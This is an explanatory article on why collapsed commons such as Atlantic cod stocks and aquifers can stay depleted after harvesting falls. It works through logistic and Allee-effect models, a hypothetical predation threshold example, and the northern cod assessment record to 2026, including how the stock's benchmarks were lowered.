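# Commons collapses that persisted after the harvesting stopped: cod, other fisheries, aquifers and the case of AI agents

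## What it means for a shared resource to stay collapsed

A commons, or common-pool resource, is a resource that many people can draw on, where whatever one person takes is no longer available to the others. Fish stocks and groundwater are standard examples. It is difficult to keep people out of a commons, and if they together take more than it replaces, it shrinks and may collapse. Some collapsed resources recover within a few years after harvesting ends, but others stay low for decades. A persistent collapse is depletion that lasts long after the harvesting that caused it has stopped or fallen sharply. It is a separate problem from overharvesting because people have already applied the obvious remedy of reducing the harvest.

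Researchers understand fairly well why separate users overdraw a commons. The economist H. Scott Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, argued that overfishing occurs because nobody owns the fish, so new boats keep joining a fishery until no profit is left. The ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, described a pasture open to all, where a herdsman who adds an animal keeps the whole gain but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing. Many communities of fishers and irrigators have avoided this outcome by agreeing on who may harvest, how much and where, monitoring one another, and punishing those who broke the rules.

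Neither argument explains why a resource should stay low after people stop using it, and Gordon's algebra implies that it would recover. *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics* (Parent, Mouysset and colleagues, 2024) gives his equation for the fish population as $P = a - bL$, where $a$ is the largest population the species can reach, $b$ is a coefficient of depletion and $L$ is the total catch. When the catch is zero, the population equals $a$. The model is static, so it doesn't describe how long recovery takes or what might prevent it.

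### The terms fishery scientists use

A stock is a population of one species in a given area that managers treat as a unit. Its spawning stock biomass (SSB) is the total weight of the fish old enough to reproduce. Recruitment is the number of young fish that enter the stock each year. Fishing mortality (F) is the rate at which fish die from fishing, and natural mortality (M) is the rate at which they die from everything else, such as predators, disease and hunger. Scientists usually express both as instantaneous yearly rates, which can be added together, so the share of fish still alive after a year is $e^{-(F+M)}$.

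A hypothetical stock of 100,000 adult fish at 2 kilograms each has a spawning stock biomass (SSB) of 200 tonnes. If natural mortality (M) is 0.2 and fishing mortality (F) is 0.5, about 50,300 fish die in a year. If 40,000 recruits join at the end of the year (counted as adults at once, for simplicity), the stock shrinks by about 10,300 fish. Without fishing, only about 18,100 fish would die, and the same 40,000 recruits would leave the stock about 21,900 fish larger, an increase of more than a fifth in the first year.

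Maximum sustainable yield (MSY) is the largest harvest that a renewable resource can replace year after year. The glossary to *Operationalizing Thresholds to Serious Harm* (Marentette, Barrett and colleagues, 2026), a research document from Canada's fisheries department, defines it as a long-term average catch under prevailing ecological and environmental conditions, so MSY falls if those conditions worsen.

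The limit reference point (LRP) is the biomass below which managers judge a stock to be seriously harmed. Canadian managers call the range below it the Critical Zone and the ranges above it the Cautious Zone and the Healthy Zone. Marentette and colleagues propose defining serious harm as a state that "may be irreversible or only slowly reversible", whether fishing or something else caused it. Older Canadian policy treats the LRP as a line below which such harm is occurring. More recent advice treats it as the point where the risk of harm starts to climb, and recommends placing it above any level at which population growth per head would begin to fall as numbers fall. A stock in the Critical Zone has therefore not necessarily passed a threshold, a level below which a resource keeps declining or fails to return even without harvesting.

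### The expected rebound

A depleted population ordinarily grows fastest per head, because each remaining fish has more food and space, so more young survive and individual fish grow faster. On this reasoning, a collapsed stock should rebound once harvesting stops, and the more depleted it is, the higher its percentage growth should be. The exception is the Allee effect, or depensation, in which growth per head falls as the population gets smaller.

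Growth per head is easy to confuse with growth in tonnes. A stock of 10 tonnes that grows by 30% in a year adds 3 tonnes, while a stock of 100 tonnes that grows by 10% adds 10. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *A fishery decision-making framework incorporating the precautionary approach*, the policy behind the three zones, warns that stocks at very low abundance generally have poor productivity. This could mean few tonnes added per year, which is consistent with the expected rebound, or low growth per head, which would be an Allee effect and put the rebound in doubt.

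Many collapsed Atlantic cod stocks have not recovered when expected. In *Catastrophic dynamics limit Atlantic cod recovery*, Sguotti, Otto and colleagues (2019) examined 19 collapsed stocks on both sides of the ocean and found that two had fully recovered, six were recovering and eleven were still depleted. The status of at least one stock has changed since then. Managers had reduced fishing on many of the eleven depleted stocks without ending it, so the count does not show that all eleven failed to respond to a halt in fishing, nor does it explain why they remained depleted.

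### Five reasons a resource may still be low

A resource can still be low years after harvesting was cut because some harvesting continued, the resource is recovering slowly, a feedback holds it down, the environment changed for other reasons, or something physically destroyed part of its capacity. Several of these explanations can apply at once, but it is important to distinguish them because a stricter closure would stop continued harvesting but would not restore a destroyed habitat.

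Continued harvesting is the most ordinary of the five and the one to rule out first. A moratorium, the official halt to a fishery, may still allow small or incidental catches, and fish that crews discard dead or that people catch to eat themselves count as much as fish that are sold. For this reason, Fisheries and Oceans Canada requires managers to count removals from every type of fishing when they apply its framework. The catch also has to be compared with the size of the stock, since 20 tonnes is 2% of a stock of 1,000 tonnes but 10% of a stock of 200. In the invented stock above, cutting F from 0.5 to 0.3 would stop the decline, but the stock would barely grow because about 39,300 fish would still die each year against 40,000 recruits.

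Suppose instead that fishing had ended and M had risen from 0.2 to 0.5. Total mortality would again be 0.5, the same 39,300 fish would die, and a survey that counted only living fish would show the same flat line. Catch records can distinguish the two cases, as can tagged fish caught in nets. If the catch records are incomplete, the estimates will tend to count caught fish as natural deaths, so an apparent rise in M may be partly due to unrecorded catches. Continued harvesting is the right explanation if F, including unrecorded catches, is large enough to offset the growth the stock would otherwise have, and if the stock grows when removals fall to almost nothing.

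A stock can recover slowly without any special mechanism holding it back. If it is at a tenth of its former size and grows by 10% a year, it takes 24 years to get back, and longer if its growth slows as it fills the available space. After eight years it is still at only about a fifth of its former size, and an observer may well call it collapsed. In a slow recovery, growth per head is positive, persists, and is about as fast as the species' age at maturity and number of surviving young would allow. A stock that stays flat for longer than its fish take to mature, with catches near zero, is not a case of slow recovery. Where surveys are imprecise, it can take many years to tell a slow rise from a flat line.

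In a feedback, the low state of the resource helps keep it low. Allee effects are one form, for instance when scattered fish have trouble finding mates. Another form works through the food web. Adult cod eat smaller forage fish, which multiply when the cod disappear, and Sguotti and colleagues name this increase as a possible obstacle to the return of cod in many of the systems that cod once dominated. A strong enough feedback produces hysteresis, where reversing a collapse takes a much larger cut in pressure than preventing it would have. One sign of a feedback is that growth or survival per head is worse when the stock is small than when it is large, with similar fishing and outside conditions in both periods. More directly, if one lucky year of recruitment lifts the stock past the threshold and it then keeps growing with nothing else changed, a feedback was probably holding it down.

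Environmental changes unrelated to the number of fish left, such as warmer water or less oxygen, can make a stock produce fewer young whatever its size. In that case, productivity should fall when the water changes rather than when the stock is depleted. Lightly fished stocks nearby with similar needs should suffer too. If conditions recover, even a very small stock should begin to grow, whereas a stock below a threshold would not.

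The effects of feedback and environmental change are hard to separate in field data, as the analysis by Sguotti and colleagues shows. They fitted a cusp model, in which a stock's response to fishing can be smooth or can jump between a high and a low state, depending on sea surface temperature (or, for one Baltic stock, the extent of oxygen-free water). The fit passed their checks for 16 of the 19 stocks. Temperature was a significant predictor in 13 of those and fishing mortality in five. In North Sea cod, their main example, fishing mortality fell drastically in the last ten years of the series, yet spawning stock biomass (SSB) remained well below its level at the start, when fishing mortality had been about the same. They call this hysteresis and attribute it to warming.

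But warming could also leave fewer fish at the same F simply by making the stock less productive, with no feedback and no second stable state. To separate the two explanations, one would have to match temperature as well as fishing and find that the size of the stock still depended on whether it had started high or low. The cusp model did fit the data better than a linear model that contained both fishing and temperature, which is some evidence for a second stable state. The researchers caution that such comparisons of fit have known weaknesses, that their method works poorly on data in which each year resembles the last, and that a statistical model cannot reveal the underlying ecological process. An experiment could reveal that process, but nobody can run one on a wild cod stock.

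Destroyed capacity differs from the other four in that the system can no longer hold as much of the resource as it once did. The clearest examples are aquifers, where heavy pumping can compact the clay layers so that they never again hold as much water. A fish stock could suffer something similar if dredging removed its spawning ground. A resource in this condition may refill quickly and then level off below its former maximum, whereas a feedback would keep it near its lowest level. Adding more of the resource helps only briefly, because the system cannot hold the surplus. The best evidence is a direct measurement of the capacity itself, such as the thickness of the clay or the area of usable habitat, before and after the collapse.

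### Recovered compared with what

Whether a resource counts as collapsed depends on the benchmark. Suppose the invented stock of 200 tonnes has an LRP of 160 tonnes, would average 400 tonnes if fished for MSY, and would reach 1,000 tonnes with no fishing. It is then out of the Critical Zone, but at half its MSY level and a fifth of its unfished size, so people could accurately describe it as recovered or not, depending on the benchmark they used. The glossary that Marentette and colleagues compiled includes other benchmarks, such as the lowest biomass from which a stock has been seen to recover.

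Benchmarks can also change, because scientists estimate them from past data, and the estimates depend heavily on whether the data include the good years. Fisheries and Oceans Canada advises using as long a series as possible. It generally allows benchmarks based solely on a period of low productivity only when nobody expects better conditions to return, either naturally or through management. Under that rule, the choice of benchmark depends on why the stock collapsed. If the environment has changed permanently, the old benchmark describes a stock that can no longer exist, and holding a fishery to it would needlessly keep boats in harbour. If a feedback or an uncounted catch is keeping the stock down, a benchmark based on the poor years makes the depleted state look normal. The choice of benchmark currently matters for northern cod, the stock off southern Labrador and eastern Newfoundland.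 Canada's March 2026 assessment placed it in the Healthy Zone partly because scientists had lowered the benchmarks.

The evidence on which explanation holds comes from population models, decades of surveys and catch records for northern cod and other stocks, and measurements of water and ground levels over aquifers. A related question is whether users stop in time. Evidence on that comes from economic and political records, experiments in which people harvest near a threshold, and tests and deployments of LLM agents, which are large language models that repeatedly observe a situation and choose actions in it.

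## How a collapse can outlast its cause: the models

Logistic growth is the simplest model of a recovering stock, and it contains no threshold. Its equation is $dN/dt = rN(1 - N/K)$, where $N$ is the size of the stock, $r$ is its growth rate per head when it is very small, and $K$ is the carrying capacity, the size at which growth stops. Growth per head is highest in the smallest stock and falls steadily to zero at $K$, so a stock of any size recovers once fishing ends. The time it needs to climb from a starting size $N_0$ to half of $K$ is

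$$t = \frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{K - N_0}{N_0}$$

For a stock at 1% of $K$, the fraction is 99 and its logarithm is about 4.6. The stock takes about 23 years to reach half of $K$ if $r = 0.2$ a year, and about 46 years if $r = 0.1$. A stock that starts at 5% of $K$ takes about 15 years at $r = 0.2$.

Growth rates in this range are realistic for cod in cold water. Myers, Mertz and Fowlow (1997), in *Maximum population growth rates and recovery times for Atlantic cod, Gadus morhua*, estimated $r$ for 20 cod populations, including 0.17 for northern cod and 0.56 for North Sea cod. The difference is due largely to age at maturity, which is about seven years in northern cod and four in the warmer North Sea. At 0.17, a stock doubles in about four years and takes 27 years to grow from 1% of $K$ to half of $K$. An earlier projection had northern cod close to its historic spawning biomass after a two-year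 moratorium. Myers and his co-authors expected recovery of Canada's depleted stocks to take at least a decade, even if fishing deaths were minimal and no Allee effect slowed the smallest stocks.

Decades of low numbers therefore do not prove that a stock has fallen below a threshold. But the logistic model predicts visible growth during those decades. A stock at 1% of $K$ with $r = 0.2$ should grow by about 22% in its first year without fishing.

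### Why growth per head can fall in a small population

An Allee effect reverses the logistic pattern at low numbers, so growth per head falls as the population shrinks. *Estimating Allee Dynamics before They Can Be Observed*, a study of polar bears, gives the usual definitions of the weak and strong forms. In a weak Allee effect, growth per head stays positive, so the population still recovers, but more slowly. In a strong one, growth per head turns negative below a threshold.

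One cause is that mates are too far apart. Abalone and sea urchins hardly move, and according to *Ten principles from evolutionary ecology essential for effective marine conservation*, their eggs often go unfertilised at low density. Another is the loss of protection in numbers, as when a school of fish becomes too small to detect or confuse a predator. Kramer and colleagues found in a meta-analysis, summarised in *Mazes to Study the Effects of Spatial Complexity, Predation and Population Density*, that these two causes are among the most common in natural populations.

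Neither problem necessarily slows the growth of the population as a whole. Urchins at low density may fertilise a smaller share of their eggs, but the young that hatch may survive better because they have more food. Gascoigne and Lipcius (2004), in *Allee effects driven by predation*, therefore separate a component Allee effect, which lowers one part of growth such as fertilisation, from a demographic Allee effect, which lowers overall growth per head. Only the demographic effect can create a threshold.

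Predators can cause an Allee effect in almost any species, including those that find mates easily. A predator needs time to catch and digest each fish, so when fish are plentiful it eats close to its maximum. As the stock shrinks, the same number of predators eat fewer fish, but the number they eat falls more slowly than the stock, so they take a larger share of it. Gascoigne and Lipcius compared different feeding patterns and found that this saturating pattern produces the strongest Allee effect when the number of predators stays constant. The effect also requires predation to be the main influence on the prey's numbers, and the prey to have few places or seasons in which they are safe.

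The mechanism works in the laboratory. In *Experimental demonstration of population extinction due to a predator driven Allee effect*, researchers kept water fleas with the midge larvae that eat them. When fleas were few, each was more likely to be eaten and growth per head was lower, and sparse populations died out faster. Water fleas in a container have little refuge and cannot leave, so the experiment is weaker evidence about fish in the open sea.

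In a predator pit, by contrast, predators hold the prey at a low but stable level. This happens when predators switch to other food once the prey become rare, so that they eat the largest share of the prey at intermediate numbers. A very small stock grows because predators ignore it, but they start hunting it again as it grows and stop the increase. To escape, the stock has to grow past the intermediate range all at once, perhaps through an unusually good year of recruitment. Kuparinen and Hutchings (2014), in *Increased natural mortality at low abundance can generate an Allee effect*, use the term more loosely, for predation that takes a larger share of a depleted stock whether or not the predators switch.

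They also tested how much extra mortality it would take to hold back cod's recovery. Their model follows individual fish with the growth, maturity and reproduction of northern cod. They fished the simulated population down to 5% of carrying capacity, stopped all fishing, and raised the main component of adult natural mortality whenever the population was below 20% of capacity. With a 50% increase, the population rebuilt about as fast as with no increase. A 75% increase delayed rebuilding severely, and with a 100% increase the population had reached only 10 to 15% of capacity after a century. The response is far from proportional, so a modest error in estimating natural mortality could turn a forecast of recovery into one of stagnation. They imposed the extra deaths without modelling any predator, so the simulation shows what such an increase would do to the stock but gives no evidence about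 what would cause one.

### The cultivation effect

With fewer adults, young cod may also lose protection from predators and competitors. Walters and Kitchell, in *Cultivation/depensation effects on juvenile survival and recruitment*, suggested that large predatory fish owe part of their abundance to eating the small forage fish that would otherwise eat or compete with their young. They called this a cultivation effect, and it appeared in their simulations with Ecosim II, a computer model of aquatic food webs.

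The effect is hard to see early in a decline because recruitment hardly drops. Fishing removes adults, so fewer young hatch, but each has more food. The young therefore spend less time feeding in the open, where predators can reach them, and a larger share survives. If adults become scarce enough, however, the forage fish multiply. They eat some of the young cod and so much of the shared food that the remaining young must spend longer in the open. Juvenile survival then falls within a few years, and in some simulations the stock could go extinct even if fishing stopped.

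Walters and Kitchell asked how a large predator could have become abundant in the first place if forage fish can suppress it. They answered that the effect cannot be overwhelming in an unfished system, and that several things could weaken it. The predator's young may eat food that forage fish do not use, or find refuges from which adults later spread, and other predators may keep the forage fish in check. Walters and Kitchell thought these other predators might explain why walleye responded differently to heavy fishing in Alberta and Wisconsin. A biologist in Alberta had told them that walleye there had stopped producing young while minnows multiplied, whereas walleye in most Wisconsin lakes had kept up strong recruitment. The Wisconsin lakes have bass and sunfish, which the Alberta lakes lack.

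The evidence was mixed. Juvenile survival fell in northern cod, consistent with the hypothesis, but six of the ten North Atlantic cod stocks that had declined by 80% or more showed no such drop. Three scientists independently examined 330 records of spawners and recruits from around the world and found between 17 and 45 that might show the predicted delayed fall in survival. The cultivation effect could explain some persistent collapses, but these figures make it a poor default explanation.

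### A worked example

The following model adds predation and fishing to logistic growth. $N$ is in thousand tonnes, time is in years, and the numbers are hypothetical.

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = 0.3N\left(1 - \frac{N}{1000}\right) - \frac{40N}{N + 100} - FN$$

The first term is logistic growth with $r = 0.3$ and a carrying capacity of 1,000. The second is what predators eat. They take at most 40 thousand tonnes a year however large the stock is, and half of that when the stock is at 100. The last term is the catch, which is fishing mortality (F) times the stock. Dividing everything by $N$ gives growth per head, which is easier to follow:

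| Stock (thousand tonnes) | Yearly growth before predation | Share that predators eat | Net growth without fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.7% | 36.4% | −6.7% |
| 39 | 28.8% | 28.8% | 0 |
| 100 | 27.0% | 20.0% | +7.0% |
| 265 | 22.1% | 11.0% | +11.1% |
| 500 | 15.0% | 6.7% | +8.3% |
| 861 | 4.2% | 4.2% | 0 |

The stock stays constant wherever growth per head equals the losses. Setting the equation to zero, dividing by $N$ and multiplying by $N + 100$ gives a quadratic:

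$$0.0003N^2 - (0.27 - F)N + (10 + 100F) = 0$$

Without fishing, its solutions are $(0.27 \pm \sqrt{0.0609})/0.0006$, or about 861 and 39. A stock slightly below 861 grows and one slightly above it shrinks, so the stock returns to 861 after a small disturbance. A stock slightly above 39 grows, but one slightly below it shrinks towards zero, so 39 is the threshold and the model has a strong Allee effect. *The Functional Response of a Generalist Predator*, a study of harriers hunting grouse, identifies stable and unstable levels in the same way, from the points where the prey's growth balances predation.

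With F = 0.1, the solutions become $(0.17 \pm 0.07)/0.0006$, or 400 and 167. Fishing has lowered the level at which the stock settles and raised the level below which it collapses. As F increases further, the two levels get closer until they meet at about 265, when F is about 0.111, the highest net growth in the table. If boats take more than 11.1% a year, they take more than the stock can replace at any size, so no high state exists and the stock declines towards zero.

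Long-run catches give little warning of how near that point is. The maximum sustainable yield (MSY) is about 41.8 thousand tonnes a year, at F = 0.087. The stock still yields 40 thousand tonnes a year at F = 0.1 and about 29 thousand just below F = 0.111, but above that the sustained catch is zero.

Suppose boats start fishing the stock of 861 at F = 0.2. Without predators, the stock would settle at 333 and could support that catch indefinitely. With predators, it falls to 50 after about 24 years. If the authorities then stop all fishing, the stock recovers, because it is still above the threshold of 39. But net growth at that size is less than 2% a year, so the stock reaches only about 66 after a decade and needs about 33 years to get back to 430, half its unfished level. If fishing instead continues for another three years, the stock falls to about 27. Even if all fishing then stops, it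 shrinks to about 20 over the following decade and continues to decline.

The example also shows hysteresis. While the stock was still large, keeping F below 0.111 would have prevented the collapse. Once the stock has fallen to 100, it grows only if F is below 0.07, and at 50 only if F is below 0.018. Returning to an F of 0.1, which the stock could support at 400, would not let a stock below 167 recover. Below 39, the stock cannot recover even at F = 0 without fewer predators, better growth or fish from elsewhere.

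### What the example assumes

The threshold depends on predators whose numbers do not fall when this prey becomes scarce, presumably because they live on other species. If they relied on this stock, some would starve or leave as it collapsed. If the predators' maximum take falls from 40 thousand tonnes to below 30 thousand, the threshold disappears and a stock of any size recovers. If it rises to 50 thousand, the threshold doubles to about 81 thousand.

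Under this assumption, other prey keep predators numerous, but they also satisfy some of the predators' appetite. McLellan, Serrouya and colleagues (2010), in *Predator-mediated Allee effects in multi-prey systems*, point out that models of this mechanism have included only the declining species, which they say is probably an oversimplification. If predators are already nearly full from eating other prey, a decline in cod leaves them with little extra appetite for the cod that remain. The share of cod they eat would then rise less than the formula implies, and the threshold would be lower or absent.

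Walters and Kitchell doubted that predators in the sea are often full, because the stomachs of fish sampled in the field rarely are. In their view, young fish hide, and how often they come out to feed limits predation. When few young fish are competing for food, they can stay hidden longer, so each one faces less risk. This would remove the cause of the threshold in the worked example. Their cultivation effect can still create a threshold, but it acts through the forage fish, so a model would have to track at least one more species to include it.

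The model produces a predator pit if predators switch to other food when the stock is scarce. With $40N^2/(N^2 + 2500)$ in place of the second term and no fishing, the stock has stable levels at about 22 and 842, separated by a threshold at about 136. If fishing stops when the stock is at 100, the stock falls to about 22 and stays there indefinitely. A depleted stock that neither dies out nor recovers resembles this version more than the original.

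The environment in the example is also constant. If colder water or poorer food lowered $r$ from 0.3 to 0.25, the threshold would rise from 39 to about 73, and a stock that had been recovering from 50 would start to shrink. The threshold exists only when $r$ is between about 0.13 and 0.4, and below that range there is no high state even without fishing. A run of bad years could therefore prevent recovery even if managers had closed the fishery in time, and a run of good years could allow it even if they had closed the fishery too late. *Fast environmental change and eco-evolutionary feedbacks can drive regime shifts in ecosystems* argues that when conditions change rapidly, populations can also shift to another state before reaching the tipping point that a steady-state calculation gives.

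### Why data from high abundance cannot reveal a threshold

A scientist might have accurate data on the example stock, but only from years when it was between 500 and 861. Over that range, a plain logistic model with $r = 0.2$ and $K = 861$ matches the stock's true growth per head to within 0.3 percentage points, a difference too small for any real survey to detect. At a stock of 39, the model predicts growth of 19% a year, when the true figure is zero. It also predicts that a stock of 27 would return to half its unfished size in about 17 years, when the actual stock would never do so. More years of data from the same range would not help, because predators take so small a share of a large stock that saturation hardly shows.

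In *Allee effects and the Allee-effect zone in northwest Atlantic cod*, Perälä, Hutchings and Kuparinen (2022) fitted two models with an Allee effect and two without to data on spawners and recruits from St Pierre Bank cod, a stock off the south coast of Newfoundland. They started with data from 1959 and added one year at a time. All four models fitted almost equally well until the mid-1970s. Once the data included years of low spawning stock biomass, the models without an Allee effect did much worse, and after 1976 the estimated probability of an Allee effect rose above 0.9. The models contained no environmental variables, so poor conditions in the years of low biomass could explain some of the pattern.

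This problem also affects how to interpret the many searches that found no Allee effects. *The dynamics of fish populations at low abundance* cites two large analyses from the 1990s that found little evidence of them in fish. In *Detection of Allee effects in marine fishes*, Perälä and Kuparinen (2017) replied that the data and statistical methods can produce such results, and that there is no sound basis for thinking the effects are rare. Walters and Kitchell had their three colleagues examine 330 records, of which between 152 and 202 contained no observations below a fifth of the largest spawning stock and so could not have revealed a threshold in that range. These missing observations weaken the case that thresholds are rare, but they don't show that thresholds are common.

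Managers who wait for data on a threshold have to let the stock approach it. Walters and Kitchell concluded that nobody could reliably estimate the critical size from records made before the effect appeared. They advised keeping spawning biomass at or above half its unfished level. In the worked example, that would be about 430 thousand tonnes and would mean giving up less than 2% of the maximum sustainable yield.

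## The northern cod record from the 1960s to 2026

Northern cod once supported one of the largest fisheries in the world, and scientists have estimates of the stock for every year since 1954. The catch figures are what fishers and governments reported. Spawning stock biomass (SSB) and fishing mortality (F) come from a statistical model that government scientists fit to catches, trawl surveys, tagged fish and other data. Each new assessment adds a year and revises earlier estimates, sometimes by a lot.

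### Decline, partial recovery and collapse

Reported catches rose through the 1960s and peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968. Foreign fleets took about 80% of that year's catch, according to Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Cod Moratorium*. Their factory trawlers could freeze fish on board and stay at sea for months. The fleets caught cod faster than the stock could replace them, and by 1978 the catch had dropped to 140,000 tonnes, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Stock Assessment of Northern Cod (NAFO Divisions 2J3KL) in 2021* (2022).

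Canada extended its jurisdiction to 200 nautical miles in 1977 and ended most foreign fishing inside that limit. The stock partly recovered in the 1980s, and reported catches held at about 240,000 tonnes a year for much of the decade. Fishing was still heavy. The 2021 assessment implies that the spawning stock averaged about 790,000 tonnes in the 1980s, so a year's catch was about 30% of that weight.

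The stock collapsed in the early 1990s. Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador puts the spawning biomass at 1.6 million tonnes in 1962 and between 72,000 and 110,000 tonnes in 1992. In July 1992 the federal government announced a two-year moratorium, which ended up lasting 32 years. The stock kept shrinking after the closure and reached its lowest point in 1995. Scientists still disagree about how many of the fish lost in those years died naturally and how many were caught but never reported.

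### Why the cuts came late

For most of the 1980s, government scientists far overestimated the number of cod. They judged the size of the stock largely from commercial catch rates, which are a good guide only if trawlers catch less as the stock shrinks. Crews had sonar and electronic navigation, so they could find the remaining shoals and keep filling their nets while the stock shrank. The scientists also left out the undersized fish that crews threw overboard, which made fishing mortality look lower than it was. Inshore fishers reported fewer and smaller cod, but the scientists relied on data from the offshore fleet.

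In 1982 the department forecast a long-term sustainable yield of 550,000 tonnes a year, more than twice what the fishery caught in most of that decade. An internal review in 1989 found that the department had overestimated the stock by as much as 100%. A 100% overestimate means there are half as many fish as managers think, so a quota meant to take 20% of them takes 40%.

A fixed quota also takes a growing share of a shrinking stock, so managers would have had to cut it as fast as the stock fell to keep fishing mortality (F) from rising. According to Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador, the government instead kept quotas up despite warnings from inshore fishers and university scientists, largely because it feared unemployment. Outside the 200-mile limit, European Union fleets caught five times the international quota of cod, flounder and redfish between 1986 and 1991. The moratorium came three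 years after the internal review.

### How far the fishing stopped

Some cod catches continued throughout the moratorium. From 1993 to 1997, people landed cod as by-catch, in food and recreational fisheries, and in surveys that the department ran with the industry. From 1998 to 2002, the department allowed a limited inshore commercial fishery for boats under 65 feet. It closed that fishery and the recreational one in April 2003, then reopened both inshore in 2006, calling the commercial one a "stewardship" fishery.

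Much of the remaining stock was inshore, where the early catches were taken. By the mid-1990s surveys could barely detect cod offshore in winter, while surveys of Smith Sound, an inlet in eastern Newfoundland, found between 10,000 and 26,000 tonnes of cod from 1995 to 2007. The spawning biomass of the entire stock was about 26,000 tonnes in 2005. Fishing mortality fell when the moratorium began and fell again after the 2003 closure, so fishing was still killing a measurable share of the stock during the first eleven years of the moratorium. This makes those years a poor test of what happens when harvesting stops.

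The years since 2004 are a better test. Fishing mortality (F) on cod aged five and over has stayed below 0.05 since then, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026), so fishing has killed fewer than one in twenty of them a year. In 2004 and 2005, crews fishing for winter flounder took more than 600 tonnes of cod as by-catch, about 2% of the 2005 spawning stock. Reported catches later rose to about 10,000 to 13,000 tonnes a year from 2016 to 2023, but the stock was also much larger by then, and the 12,881 tonnes reported in 2017 were about 3% of that year's spawning stock.

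Reported catches leave out most of the recreational fishery, because recreational fishers do not have to report what they land. Scientists estimate the recreational catch from the tags that fishers return from tagged cod, after correcting for the share that each group fails to return. For example, if commercial fishers land 10,000 tonnes and the corrected counts are 100 commercial tags and 20 recreational tags, the recreational catch is about 2,000 tonnes, provided the same proportion of cod is tagged where each group fishes. The estimates averaged 1,921 tonnes a year from 2006 to 2019.

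*Assessment of the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock in NAFO Divisions 2J3KL* (Regular, Skanes and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that can set the true catch from 10% to 57% above the reported catch for most years since 2006. Even at the upper limit, the 2017 catch would be about 20,300 tonnes, or 4.5% of spawning stock biomass. These limits are assumptions that scientists and fishing representatives agreed on in meetings. The model would tend to count any illegal catch above the upper limit as natural mortality, so a low estimate of fishing mortality is not independent proof that there was little illegal fishing.

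Unless such hidden catches were very large, fishing after 2004 could have slowed a recovery but not prevented one. Fishing mortality (F) below 0.05 would offset less than a third of the growth rate of 0.17 that Myers and his co-authors estimated for a small northern cod stock.

### The stock's return

The stock remained very small for ten years after its low point, then grew quickly. Regular and colleagues estimated that SSB rose from 26,000 tonnes in 2005 to 451,000 in 2017. Total biomass, which includes fish too young to spawn, rose from 86,000 to 700,000 tonnes, or about 19% a year. This is close to what Myers and his co-authors would have predicted without fishing, since their rate of 0.17 is equivalent to 18.5% a year. SSB grew faster than total biomass, probably in part because more cod were surviving to older ages.

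Most of the increase in SSB came between 2010 and 2016, when the stock grew rapidly after a period of stagnation. It then stopped growing until 2024, while still well below its average size in the 1980s. The department's scientists think this recent pause was probably caused by a shortage of capelin, the small fish that northern cod depend on for food.

In March 2026 department scientists estimated that SSB was 542,000 tonnes at the start of the year, with a 95% confidence interval of 423,000 to 696,000. That is 2.3 times the limit reference point (LRP). They gave the stock a 70% probability of being in the Healthy Zone. This was the first assessment since the moratorium to place northern cod in that zone.

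### How the benchmark moved

From 2010 to 2023, the limit reference point (LRP) for northern cod was the average spawning stock biomass (SSB) of the 1980s, the last period with medium recruitment. In the 2021 assessment, Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimated SSB at 411,000 tonnes, or 52% of the LRP, which was well inside the Critical Zone. These figures imply an LRP of about 790,000 tonnes.

At a meeting in October 2023, the department adopted a new model and a new rule for setting the LRP. The old model covered the years from 1983. The new one started in 1954 and included surveys of juvenile cod, so scientists could estimate how recruitment depends on the size of the spawning stock. They used that relationship to calculate the SSB that would produce the maximum sustainable yield (MSY), and set the LRP at 40% of that SSB. According to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern (2J3KL) Atlantic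 Cod Assessment Framework* (2024), SSB in 2021 was 368,000 tonnes, slightly less than the old model's estimate but 1.16 times the new LRP. The new LRP was therefore about 317,000 tonnes. The department attributed the change in status to the lower LRP, not to an increase in cod.

The LRP has continued to fall under the same rule. It was 276,000 tonnes in the 2024 assessment, and the ratios in the next two assessments imply about 259,000 in 2025 and 238,000 in 2026. The department had no boundary between the Cautious and Healthy Zones for this stock until after the 2025 assessment. It now uses 80% of the SSB that produces MSY, which is twice the LRP. The table below applies that boundary to every LRP since October 2023 and shows which zone the 2026 stock of 542,000 tonnes would fall in under each.

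| Benchmark | LRP (tonnes) | 2026 SSB divided by LRP | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 1980s, used until 2023 | about 790,000 | 0.69 | Critical |
| October 2023 | about 317,000 | 1.71 | Cautious |
| March 2024 | 276,000 | 1.96 | Cautious |
| March 2025 | about 259,000 | 2.09 | Healthy |
| March 2026 | about 238,000 | 2.28 | Healthy |

Even at the top of the 2026 confidence interval, the stock would be in the Critical Zone under the old benchmark and about 10,000 tonnes short of the Healthy Zone under the 2024 benchmark.

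Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2024* (2024) also understates the revision, stating that the previous LRP was roughly 40% higher than the new one. That would make the old LRP about 386,000 tonnes, which is below the 411,000 tonnes estimated for the stock in 2021. A stock at 52% of the old LRP instead implies that the old LRP was between two and three times the new one.

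Between the 2021 and 2026 assessments, the ratio of SSB to the LRP rose from 0.52 to 2.28, a factor of about 4.4. Most of this increase came from lowering the LRP, which fell by a factor of 3.3, while the estimate of SSB rose by a factor of 1.3. Since the 2024 assessment, however, the increase has come mostly from the estimate of SSB, which has risen by 58%, while the LRP has fallen by 14%.

The limit reference point (LRP) falls even when the rule for setting it stays the same, because it depends on how well cod survive and grow. If natural mortality (M) rises, fewer fish live long enough to spawn repeatedly, and the model calculates that a smaller spawning stock biomass (SSB) produces the maximum sustainable yield (MSY). The model averages over all years since 1954, so each new year of poor survival lowers the LRP. A stock of constant size can then appear healthier because its fish are dying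 faster. Fisheries and Oceans Canada warned of this problem in the 2024 assessment. In 2026 it acknowledged that the stock's perceived status had tended to improve more than the change in biomass justified.

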